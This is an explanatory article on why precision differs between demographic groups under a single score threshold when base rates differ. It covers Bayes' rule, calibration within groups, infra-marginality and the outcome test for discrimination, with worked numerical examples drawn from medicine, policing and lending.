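# Precision by group under a single threshold when base rates differ

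## Scores, thresholds, precision and base rates

Many organisations score people and act on the scores. A court may use an estimate of the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, and a hospital may use an estimate of the chance that a tumour is malignant. The organisation picks a threshold and flags everyone whose score is at or above it. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the predicted condition. With one threshold for everybody, precision can differ widely between demographic groups, partly because the groups differ in their base rate, which is the share of each group that has the condition. The same score and threshold can give a precision of 75% in one group and less than 50% in another.

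### From a score to a decision

A score need not be a probability. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, produces a number from 1 to 10. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of using body mass index, with a threshold of 30, as a crude score for the risk of diabetes. If the score does estimate a probability, and false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, the best rule is to flag everyone whose chance of having the condition is above one half, since this makes the fewest errors. The threshold should be higher if false alarms are worse and lower if missed cases are worse.

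In medicine, missing a case usually does more harm than a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced rather than conservative surgery when that probability is at least 10%. This threshold means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries, asked for a reasonable range, gave thresholds from 5% (nineteen needless operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgement about harms that the model cannot supply.

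A fixed threshold puts each person into one of four classes. Van Calster and colleagues had data on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the rule flags 578 of them. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives, TP) and 164 a benign one (false positives, FP). Among the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives, TN) and 20 a malignant one (false negatives, FN). "Positive" means only that the rule predicts the condition, which is often something bad for the person, such as defaulting on a loan.

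All the basic measures are ratios of these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Ovarian tumours, threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | How common is the condition in this group, flagged or not? | 434 / 894 = 49% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the people with the condition, what share gets a flag? | 414 / 434 = 95% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the people without the condition, what share gets a flag anyway? | 164 / 460 = 36% |
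| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the flagged people, what share has the condition? | 414 / 578 = 72% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | Of all decisions, flags and non-flags, what share is right? | 710 / 894 = 79% |

Medical writers tend to say "prevalence" for base rate, "sensitivity" for true positive rate and "positive predictive value" for precision. Computer scientists often say "recall" for true positive rate. A threshold of 10% yields a precision of 72% because 10% is the lowest estimated risk that is flagged, and many of the flagged women had estimates far above it.

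The true positive rate and precision have the same numerator, the 414 women correctly flagged, but different denominators. The true positive rate divides by the number of people who have the condition, and nobody knows who they are when making the decision. Precision divides by the number of people flagged, and the flag is all that a doctor or police officer knows at that point.

People often confuse the share of ill patients who test positive with the share of patients testing positive who are ill. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. For each problem, participants were given the prevalence of a disease and the error rates of a test, and had to say how likely a patient with a positive result is to be ill. Between 65%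 and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that also took their confidence into account. One problem concerned a prostate cancer test that comes out positive for about 86% of patients with the disease. Someone who confuses the two shares would wrongly conclude that a man with a positive result has an 86% chance of cancer.

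Precision is easier to work out from counts of people than from percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely colon cancer is after a positive test for blood in the stool. The physicians were told that 0.3% of people have the cancer, that half of those test positive, and that 3% of people without it also test positive. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Another 24 physicians received the same facts as counts of people, and 16 of them found the right answer, about 5%. Of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer and 15 of them test positive, as do about 300 of the 9,970 without it, so 15 of the roughly 315 people who test positive have the cancer.

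### One test, two groups

Suppose a test flags 80% of the people who have a condition and wrongly flags 10% of the people who don't, in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 30% in one ("the 30% group") and 10% in the other ("the 10% group").

| | 30% group | 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 300 | 100 |
| True positives | 240 | 80 |
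| False negatives | 60 | 20 |
| People without the condition | 700 | 900 |
| False positives | 70 | 90 |
| True negatives | 630 | 810 |
| Flagged people | 310 | 170 |
| Precision | 240 / 310 = 77% | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| Accuracy | 870 / 1,000 = 87% | 890 / 1,000 = 89% |

In the 30% group, 77% of the flags are right, compared with 47% in the 10% group, so more than half of the people flagged in the 10% group do not have the condition. The test is no worse at recognising the condition in that group, but the group contains a third as many people with it, which cuts the true positives from 240 to 80, and more people without it, which raises the false positives from 70 to 90.

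Pooled precision across both groups is 320 of 480, or 67%. An operator who knows only that number underestimates precision for one group and greatly overestimates it for the other.

The example keeps the true and false positive rates equal across groups to isolate the effect of the base rate. With real scores, those rates usually differ between groups too, and precision also changes when the threshold moves. But the base rate alone can change precision a great deal. Hefter and colleagues cite a calculation by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, for a rapid Covid test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. The test's precision is 2.0% when 5 people in 10,000 are infected and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

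### Why accuracy misleads

Unlike precision, accuracy is slightly higher in the 10% group (89%) than in the 30% group (87%), even though most of the test's flags in the 10% group are wrong. In the table, 810 of the 890 correct decisions in the 10% group are for people who did not have the condition and were not flagged. When a condition is rare, these easy cases largely determine accuracy.

A rule that flags no one is right about 900 of the 1,000 people in the 10% group. That makes it 90% accurate, one percentage point more than the test, though it finds none of the 100 people who have the condition. In the 30% group the same rule is only 70% accurate. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox, and it comes up in practice wherever the outcome is rare. According to *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer*, an algorithm for a population in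 which 10% of patients die can reach an accuracy of 0.90 by predicting that every patient will live.

When a condition is rare, a rule that flags people at random can still have high accuracy. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology*, Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues (2025) imagine a "Blind Cardiologist" who screens heart recordings for atrial fibrillation but cannot see them. Knowing that about 2% of people have the disorder, the cardiologist flags 2% of patients at random and is 96.1% accurate. Out of 10,000 patients, the cardiologist flags 200, of whom about 4 have the disorder.

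Researchers disagree about what to report instead. Isaksen and colleagues recommend the true positive rate, precision and the F1 score, which averages the two. Van Calster and colleagues reject F1 because it leaves out the true negatives and is hard to interpret, and they want a measure that explicitly weighs the harm of each kind of error. This disagreement is about how to judge a model as a whole. For deciding how far to trust a flag, the relevant measure is precision within the flagged person's group.

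People often use "accuracy" to mean precision in public claims about a system, and they do not always make that clear. An officer who hears that the test above is 89% accurate in the 10% group, and takes this as the chance that a flag is correct, will expect 89 correct flags in every 100 but get 47.

### Calibration

Precision and accuracy depend only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Calibration concerns the number itself. In the definition that Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use, a score S is calibrated if, among all the people with a score of s, a fraction s have the condition:

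P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s,

where Y = 1 stands for having it. Of all the people who score 0.7, seven in ten should have the condition. A score is calibrated within groups if the same holds in every group a taken by itself:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, treat calibration within groups as a condition of fairness. They argue that without it, anyone who makes decisions from the scores has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. This would happen, for example, if a score of 0.7 corresponded to an actual 80% chance of the outcome in one group and 60% in another.

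Calibration over the whole population does not secure this. Give all 2,000 people in the example above the same score, 0.2:

- Together, 400 of the 2,000 have the condition, which is 20%, so the score is calibrated overall.
- Separately, the shares are 30% and 10%, so the score is calibrated in neither group.

Errors of opposite sign can cancel even in a useful score, not just in one that gives everyone the same value. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports an audit of a health-care score, converted into a prediction of illness, on synthetic data from a study of that score. The audit detected no error overall, but it found that the predictions were too low in a subset holding a third of the patient-years, where Black patients were over-represented, and too high elsewhere. The original score had been approximately calibrated within racial groups for a different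 outcome, the cost of care. Black patients incurred lower costs at the same level of illness, so the score understated their needs, and a check against costs alone could not reveal this.

Some papers use a weaker definition of calibration. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group, without requiring that likelihood to equal the score. This suits a tool like COMPAS, where a score of 7 was never supposed to mean a 70% chance of reoffending. The two definitions differ little, because replacing each score with the share of people at that score who turn out to have the condition gives a score that is calibrated within groups in the full sense.

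According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group. For example, the people who score 0.7 and have the condition form a group in which the true share is 100%. Calibration within groups therefore depends on which groups somebody chose to check. Benger and Ligett point out that even perfectly calibrated scores generally give groups unequal precision under a single threshold.

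### Why systems use a single threshold

Operators have several reasons to use one threshold for every group. A single threshold is easier to build, explain and audit. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto also cite a theorem that the rule with the lowest total expected cost is always a single threshold on the true probability, provided that one accepts the cost framework and that the score means the same thing for everyone. A single threshold also looks like equal treatment. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) defends a version of this view, in which uniform thresholds are appropriate so long as errors are no worse for the members of one group than for those of another. Whether the resulting unequal precision is itself unfair is a separate question. Very often, the operator could not set separate thresholds anyway, because nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. According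 to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that audit their systems for fairness lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people decline to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. Even American lenders, whose fair-lending programmes are among the oldest of their kind, typically test with estimated rather than recorded race, and *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) adds that they have no established way to estimate most other characteristics.

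## Why precision separates when base rates differ

The test in the earlier example worked the same way in both groups, but its flags were correct far more often in the group with a 30% base rate than in the group with a 10% base rate. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains this difference and how it changes as the threshold moves.

### The formula

Take a group with N members and a base rate p, and fix a threshold t. In that group N × p people have the condition, and the rule flags a share TPR(t) of them, the true positive rate at that threshold. The other N × (1 − p) people do not have it, and the rule flags a share FPR(t) of them, the false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives precision, and N cancels:

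precision(t) = p × TPR(t) / [p × TPR(t) + (1 − p) × FPR(t)].

The true and false positive rates describe how the score behaves, while the base rate is the share of the group that is positive. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) rely on this distinction when testing software that recognises objects in photographs. If a researcher adds photographs without neckties to a test set, the software's true and false positive rates for "necktie" stay about the same, but its precision falls.

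Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones, instead of by all flags, gives a simpler version in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR(t) / FPR(t)].

The left side is the odds that a flag is right. The base-rate odds, p / (1 − p), are the odds that a random member of the group has the condition. A flag multiplies those odds by TPR / FPR, which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio. For the test in the earlier example, this ratio was 8 (80% over 10%). A flag therefore raised the odds from 3/7 to 24/7 in the 30% group, for a precision of 77%, and from 1/9 to 8/9 in the 10% group, for a precision of 47%.

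If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the ratio of their odds of a correct flag equals the ratio of their base-rate odds. For base rates of 30% and 10%, that ratio is (3/7) / (1/9), or about 3.9, and moving the threshold does not change it.

The same formula gives the strength of evidence needed to reach a given certainty. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) looks for features of a loan application, such as a ZIP code, that reveal an applicant's demographic group. Sharma prefers to fix the strength of the evidence and let the certainty vary by group, because the evidence needed for a fixed certainty depends on the group's share of applicants. To make membership at least 95% certain, a feature must be at least 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group makes up half of the applicants, about 614 times if it makes up 3%, and only 4.75 times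 if it makes up 80%. A feature that is 19 times as common among members makes membership only 37% certain for the 3% group. An operator who applies one threshold to groups whose scores are distributed alike also fixes the strength of the evidence and lets the certainty vary, perhaps without noticing.

### A model with two groups

A yes-or-no test has one true positive rate and one false positive rate. A score has a pair of these rates for every threshold, so showing how precision changes with the threshold requires a model of the scores. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 1.5 among people with the condition and another with mean 0 among people without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. These distributions are the same in two equally large groups, A and B, which differ only in their base rates of 30% and 10%, respectively.

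A threshold of 1 is half a standard deviation below the average score of people with the condition, so the rule flags 69.1% of them. It is one standard deviation above the average for people without the condition, so the rule flags 15.9% of them. In A, where 30% have the condition, correct flags make up 0.3 × 0.691 = 0.207 of the group and wrong flags 0.7 × 0.159 = 0.111, so precision is 0.207 / 0.318, or 65%. In B, where 10% have the condition, the same calculation gives 33%.

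| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Ratio of the two | Precision in A | Precision in B | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 1.9 | 44.4% | 17.2% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 15.9% | 4.4 | 65.1% | 32.6% | 52.1% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 | 85.3% | 60.1% | 77.2% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.13% | 49.5 | 95.5% | 84.6% | 92.5% |

Pooled precision is closer to A's precision than to B's because more of the flags come from A. At a threshold of 2, the rule flags 108 of every 1,000 people in A and 51 of every 1,000 in B.

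This way of modelling scores comes from research on discrimination. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) used two normal distributions per group to analyse 2.7 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2012. They proved that, if the two distributions have the same standard deviation, only two numbers matter: the base rate, and the distance between the two means measured in standard deviations. At a distance of 1.5, a random person with the condition outscores a random person without it 86% of the time. Statisticians call this share the AUC, a common measure of how well a score distinguishes people with the condition from people without it. Pierson and colleagues also found that the model can approximate two families of curves often used for risk, the logit-normal closely and the beta moderately well.

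The strongest assumption here is that scores have the same distribution in A and B among people with the condition, and also among people without it. This isolates the effect of the base rate, but it also means that the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. A person who scores exactly 1 has a 38% chance of having the condition in A and a 14% chance in B. Calibrating the score within each group would remove that difference and narrow the precision gap, but not close it.

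### How the gap widens and narrows

At the lowest threshold the rule flags everyone, so precision equals the base rate, which is 30% in A and 10% in B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Raising the threshold first widens the gap, to 27 points at a threshold of 0 and a maximum of 32.5 points just above 1. The gap then narrows to 25 points at 2 and 11 points at 3.

At every threshold, the odds that a flag is correct are 3.9 times as high in A as in B. The gap in percentage points changes because precision cannot exceed 100%. At a threshold of 3, the odds are about 21 to 1 in A and 5.5 to 1 in B, and both correspond to high precision. In the middle of the range, where precision is somewhat above 50% in one group and somewhat below it in the other, the same factor produces a gap of about 33 percentage points.

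The precision gap between A and B becomes small only at thresholds where the rule finds few of the people with the condition. Out of 1,000 people in B, 100 have the condition, and at a threshold of 3 the rule correctly flags about 7 of them and wrongly flags about 1 other person. Reaching 90% precision takes a threshold of about 2.35 in A, which finds a fifth of the true cases, and about 3.36 in B, which finds 3% of them.

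This partial convergence depends on the model's normal distributions, under which the ratio of the two rates grows without limit as the threshold rises, so precision approaches 100% in both groups. Real scores often have a maximum, such as 10 on the COMPAS scale, and the ratio there may be modest. If the strictest available threshold gave a ratio of 10, precision would be 81% in A and 53% in B.

Precision is also more sensitive to the base rate when the base rate is low. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) plots precision against the base rate for a test with fixed error rates and identifies the point where the curve bends most sharply. Below that base rate, according to the paper, the test begins to fail. At the bend, a one-point change in the base rate changes precision by about one point. For the model at a threshold of 2, the bend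 is at a base rate of 21%, which lies between the base rates of the two groups. A one-point drop in the base rate would lower precision by about 0.6 points in A and about 2.7 points in B. A small error in the estimated base rate therefore changes estimated precision most in groups where the condition is rare.

Precision can also affect who applies. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024) study a firm that screens job candidates with a score, then gives those who pass an accurate test that costs them time or money. Candidates can look up the firm's precision for people like them, which is the share of those passing the screening who turn out to be qualified. Applying makes sense only if that share is at least the cost of the test divided by the value of the job. If the firm drops the screening and tests everyone, each group's precision equals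 its base rate. Groups with a base rate below that ratio then don't apply, even though the firm treats every applicant alike.

In one simulation, Horowitz and colleagues trained a standard model on two groups with normally distributed scores and base rates of 50% and 15%. The model was given each person's group and required higher scores from the 15% group. That should have raised the group's precision, but its lower base rate had a stronger effect, and its precision curve still lay below the other group's. With a test cost of 0.8, only members of the 50% group applied.

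### When a higher threshold lowers precision

Precision rises at every step in the table because the model has a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that the ratio never falls as the score increases. The likelihood ratio at a score s compares how often s occurs among people with the condition and among people without it. The positive likelihood ratio makes the same comparison for everyone at or above the threshold. In the model, the likelihood ratio at s equals exp(1.5s − 1.125), so each additional point of score multiplies the odds of having the condition by about 4.5. People above a threshold are therefore more likely to have the condition than people exactly at it. Raising the threshold slightly removes the flagged people least likely to have the condition, which increases precision among the rest. This argument doesn't depend on the base rate, so precision rises in both A and B.

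Precision can rise steadily with the threshold under a weaker requirement. Horowitz and colleagues proved that it does so if and only if, at every threshold, the people above it are on average at least as likely to have the condition as the people at it. The probability of having the condition may therefore fall over part of the score range. In their example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person with score s has the condition with probability (s − 1/3)² + 1/3. That probability falls from 44% at a score of 0 to 33% at a score of 1/3, then climbs to 78% at a score of 1. Precision still rises throughout, from 44% to 48% to 78% with thresholds at those three scores, because the high probabilities among top scorers keep the average above each threshold rising.

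Precision does fall if the highest scores come mostly from people without the condition. To see this, keep the means of the model at 1.5 and 0, but let the people with the condition vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. In group A the results are:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 69% |
| 1.7 | 34.5% | 4.5% | 77% |
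| 2.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 30% |

A score of 3 is three standard deviations above the mean both for people with the condition and for people without it, so a threshold of 3 flags the same share of each. A flag then adds no information, and precision equals the base rate, 30% in A and 10% in B. With a threshold above 3, a flagged person is less likely to have the condition than a random member of the group. Raising the threshold from 1.7 to 3 makes flags much less reliable.

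Pierson and colleagues proved that in the two-normal model, risk always rises with the score only if the two standard deviations are equal. They restrict themselves to that case because otherwise a threshold on the score does not correspond to a threshold on risk. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026), which presents a method for detecting discrimination in police stops, makes the same assumption because otherwise the data may not determine what threshold the officers used. Both papers assume equal standard deviations because their methods need them, so the assumption is not evidence that real scores have them.

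Horowitz and colleagues simulated ten groups with randomly drawn base rates, average scores and spreads. Most of the precision curves rose, though not all smoothly, and they rose at different speeds. The curve for one group with a low base rate climbed quickly and overtook curves that had started above it, while the curves for two groups with almost the same base rate ended up far apart. The base rate sets where a group's curve starts, and its later course depends on how well the score separates people with the condition from the others in that group.

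### Base rate and discriminating power

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the model of Pierson and colleagues to calculate precision and the false positive rate for many combinations of base rate and AUC. In these calculations, precision rises with the base rate at a given threshold, and it rises with the threshold if base rate and AUC stay fixed. The false positive rate also rises with the base rate and is particularly sensitive to it. Groups that face the same threshold can therefore have very different precision and false positive rates.

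Their threshold applies to a person's estimated risk, whereas the threshold in the table above applies to a raw score, so their false positive rate depends on the base rate and the one in the table does not. In a group where the condition is more common, a larger share of the people without it have risk estimates above the threshold. If the raw score has the same distribution among people without the condition in both groups, they are equally likely to cross the threshold in either group.

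Discriminating power also has a large effect on precision in the raw-score model. Reducing the distance between the two means from 1.5 to 0.75 lowers the AUC from 86% to 70%. At a threshold of 1, it also lowers precision from 65% to 52% in A and from 33% to 22% in B. If a score discriminated this much less well in one group than in another, precision would differ between them even if their base rates were the same.

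### The same gap from different causes

An auditor who sees only that flags are right 85% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in another cannot infer why. The model can produce exactly these figures in several ways. Group A, at a threshold of 2, has a precision of 85%. Compare it with B and with two new groups:

- C has the same base rate as A, and the people in it with the condition score as they do in A. The people without the condition score higher than in A, with a mean of 0.65 instead of 0.
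- D is identical to A, but the operator flags its members from a score of 0.78 instead of 2.

| Group | Base rate | Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 85% |
| B | 10% | 2 | 30.9% | 2.3% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 2 | 30.9% | 8.9% | 60% |
| D | 30% | 0.78 | 76.4% | 21.8% | 60% |

The risk of a wrong flag for someone without the condition differs across these groups. In B it is 2.3%, the same as in A. In C it is almost four times as high, because the score is wrong about people without the condition more often than in A. In D it is almost ten times as high because the operator holds D to a stricter standard, not because of any fault in the score.

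The odds form of precision lets anyone who knows all the quantities separate the causes of a gap. The odds that a flag is right are 5.8 to 1 in A and about 1.5 to 1 in the other three groups, a difference of a factor of 3.9. In B, the whole factor comes from the base-rate odds, while in C and D it comes from the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Real gaps can combine several causes. For example, a group with a base rate of 20%, a true positive rate of 30.9% and a false positive rate of 5.1% would also have a precision of 60%.

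Comparing precision at several thresholds also helps. At thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, precision is 17%, 33%, 60% and 85% in B, and 35%, 45%, 60% and 75% in C. The two curves cross at 2, and as the threshold falls, each approaches its group's base rate. But an operator can calculate precision from outcomes for the flagged people alone, while the base rate and the true and false positive rates also require outcomes for everyone else. For example, police who search only the people above their threshold never find out how many of the others were carrying contraband.

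Equal precision is no easier to interpret. Chouldechova rearranges the formula to isolate the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal. With base rates of 30% and 10%, for example, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate must be 3.9 times as high in the 30% group. An auditor who checks only precision would miss this difference.

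Hall and colleagues conclude that anyone testing an image classifier should either compare true and false positive rates, or give every group in the test set the same proportion of positive examples before comparing precision. That is sensible for their purpose, because the proportion of pictures with a necktie in most image collections depends on how someone assembled the collection. It suits a police force or a hospital less well, because there the base rate is a fact about the people the system scores, and an operator has to know how often a flag on one of them will be right.

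Researchers on discrimination have long compared the success rates of searches between groups, and a search's success rate is its precision. In the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, a lower success rate for searches of minority pedestrians is a sign that officers search them on weaker evidence. Pierson and colleagues describe a simple case in which this inference is wrong. Suppose that white pedestrians have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying a weapon, that Black pedestrians have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and that officers can tell which chance each person has. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, they find weapons in 75% of searches of white people and 50% of searches of Black people, although they apply the same standard to both groups.

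*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports how often such mistakes happen in simulations built on risk distributions estimated from real data. The simulated decision makers applied either the same threshold to every group or different ones, so the right answer was always known. The outcome test frequently indicated discrimination where there was none, and sometimes indicated discrimination against the group that the decision makers had favoured.

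## When the score is calibrated within each group

In the two-group normal model, calibrating the score within each group narrows the precision gap between A and B but does not close it. Calibration makes the share of people with the condition at each score the same in both groups. Precision is the average of these shares over everyone whose score reaches the threshold, and two groups rarely have the same mix of scores above it.

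### Precision as an average score

Suppose a score is calibrated in a group and the operator flags everyone at or above t. Of the flagged people who score s, a fraction s have the condition. Multiplying each score by the number of people who have it, and adding up the results, gives the number of correct flags. Dividing by the number of people flagged gives their average score. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, prove this for any rule that acts on a calibrated score. For a threshold, within each group,

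precision(t) = E[S | S ≥ t].

If the threshold is so low that the rule flags everyone, the formula gives the average score of the whole group, which equals the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same distribution of calibrated scores, whatever information goes into the score.

Take three groups of 100 people, E, F and G, in which everybody has a calibrated score of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The operator flags everyone who scores at least 0.5.

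| Group | People at 0.1 | People at 0.6 | People at 0.9 | Base rate | Flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50 | 20 | 30 | 44% | 50 | 78% |
| F | 80 | 16 | 4 | 21% | 20 | 66% |
| G | 95 | 1 | 4 | 14% | 5 | 84% |

In E, 12 of the 20 people at 0.6 and 27 of the 30 at 0.9 have the condition, so 39 of the 50 flags (78%) are correct. In F, the expected number of correct flags is 9.6 + 3.6 = 13.2 out of 20 (66%). The score is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of the people at 0.6 have the condition in each. Precision is higher in E because three fifths of the flagged people there score 0.9, compared with one fifth in F.

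Group G has the lowest base rate and the highest precision, because most of the few people flagged in it score 0.9. With a calibrated score, a group's precision depends on how its scores above the threshold are distributed, so a lower base rate does not always mean lower precision.

That spread depends partly on the information behind the score. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that informative features move a group's scores towards 0 and 1, while weak ones leave them close to the base rate. At the extreme, an operator who ignores everything about the members of E except their group would give them all a score of 0.44. This score is perfectly calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.5 the operator would flag nobody in E. Corbett-Davies and Goel liken such coarse scoring to redlining, the illegal practice in which American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that scores applicants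 by ZIP code alone can have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people who live in areas with high default rates.

### What calibration cannot guarantee

One threshold does equalise precision in E, F and G. If the operator flags only the people at 0.9, precision is 90% in all three groups. Canetti and colleagues show that this always works when every group uses the same set of scores and the threshold is the highest of them, because everyone flagged then has the same score. However, the rule misses most cases. In F it finds fewer than 4 of the about 21 people with the condition.

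They also prove that no other single threshold can be relied on to equalize precision. Their proof uses two groups that share ten possible scores. In one group, equal numbers of people have each score, and in the other, the number of people at a score is proportional to the score. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 75% in the first group and 79% in the second. The second group has higher precision at every threshold below the top score, because a larger share of its flagged people have high scores. Flagging only a random share of the people exactly at the threshold doesn't remove the difference.

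A single threshold gives two groups equal precision if their precision curves happen to cross there. Calibration within each group does not guarantee that the curves cross, or that they cross at a threshold an operator would want to use.

Benger and Ligett point out that precision stays unequal even when each person's score is their true probability of having the condition, given everything known about them. They illustrate this with American credit scores, where the condition is repaying a loan. A single threshold on calibrated scores gave a precision of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for Black borrowers. Among those below the threshold, 20% of white and 13% of Black borrowers would have repaid.

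Benger and Ligett define predictive parity as equality in both of these quantities, precision and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who have the condition. The two are tied together by the base rate:

base rate = (share flagged × precision) + (share not flagged × false omission rate).

The base rate is thus a weighted average of precision and the false omission rate, so it lies between them. If two groups have the same precision and the same false omission rate, that precision must be above the higher base rate, the false omission rate must be below the lower one, and the operator must flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate. This is hard to arrange for groups E and F. At a threshold of 0.5, the false omission rate is 10% in both, since everyone below the threshold scores 0.1. To raise precision in F from 66% to the 78% in E, the operator would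 have to flag only about 3 of the 16 people who score 0.6, chosen at random, which would raise the false omission rate in F to 17%.

A flag is a score with only two values. It means the same thing in every group, and so is calibrated in the weak sense, only if precision and the false omission rate are both equal across groups. Replacing a detailed score with a flag merges people with very different risks, and the mix of risks within each merged category differs between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that this also happens when an agency reports risk as "low", "medium" or "high", even if it draws the boundaries at the same risk for everyone.

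### Marginal precision and the split of the gap

Marginal precision is the chance that a person exactly at the threshold has the condition. With a score calibrated within groups and a threshold of t, it equals t in every group. Ordinary precision averages over everyone the threshold selects, most of whom score higher than t. Economists call the people above the threshold infra-marginal. They use the term infra-marginality when the average risk of these people differs between groups even though people at the threshold have equal risk.

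In the normal model, part of the precision gap would remain if the score were calibrated within each group. The rest arises because the same raw score corresponds to different probabilities in A and B. At a raw threshold of 2, precision is 85.3% in A and 60.1% in B. A person scoring exactly 2 has a 74% chance of having the condition in A and 42% in B, so the operator accepts a much lower probability when flagging people in B.

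If the operator now flags everyone whose risk is at least 74%, whatever their group, nothing changes in A. In B, the likelihood ratio at the threshold must be 3.9 times as high to offset the lower base-rate odds. Each point of raw score multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so B's raw-score threshold rises by 0.9, to 2.9. The rule then flags 8.1% of the people in B with the condition and 0.19% of those without it, for a precision of 82.8%.

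The precision gap shrinks from 25 points to 2.5. Nearly 23 points came from using a raw score that was not calibrated within each group, and the other 2.5 come from infra-marginality. However, treating people with the same risk equally eliminates most of the correct flags in B. At a raw threshold of 2, the rule flags 51 of every 1,000 people in B, of whom 31 have the condition. At 2.9, it flags 10, of whom 8 have it.

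How the gap divides depends heavily on where the threshold is.

| Same risk threshold in both groups | Raw threshold in A | Raw threshold in B | Precision in A | Precision in B | Gap | Gap if B also used A's raw threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0 | 0.9 | 44.4% | 30.5% | 14 points | 27 points |
| 38% | 1 | 1.9 | 65.1% | 57.1% | 8 points | 33 points |
| 74% | 2 | 2.9 | 85.3% | 82.8% | 2.5 points | 25 points |
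| 93% | 3 | 3.9 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 points | 11 points |

If an operator flags only near-certain cases, everyone flagged has a risk close to 100%, so the groups' average risks can differ only slightly. At a risk threshold of 12%, the people flagged range from unlikely to almost certain cases, and infra-marginality explains half of the gap in precision. Medical thresholds tend to be low, such as the 10% used for ovarian tumours, so calibrating a score within groups would remove less of the gap there than in a system that acts only on strong evidence.

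The split between infra-marginality and miscalibration also depends on which group's risk threshold the operator keeps. If the operator applies B's 42% threshold to both groups instead of A's 74%, the raw threshold in A falls to 1.1 and precision in A falls to 67.4%. Precision in B is 60.1%, so a gap of 7 points remains. Across the two choices, infra-marginality accounts for between a tenth and three tenths of the original gap, and miscalibration accounts for most of it.

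### The outcome test and its flaw

Economists and legal scholars encountered the difference between marginal and average precision in tests for discrimination well before it arose in debates about algorithms. The benchmark test for bias compares how often a bank lends to different groups, or how often police search them. It can mislead because the groups may differ in legitimately relevant ways that the researcher cannot observe.

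Becker's outcome test looks at how decisions turn out. Becker argued that if a bank holds everyone to the same standard, its loans to minority borrowers should be repaid as often as its loans to white borrowers, even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank must be lending only to exceptionally good ones. For police searches, a lower success rate among minority members is the sign of bias, because being searched is a burden.

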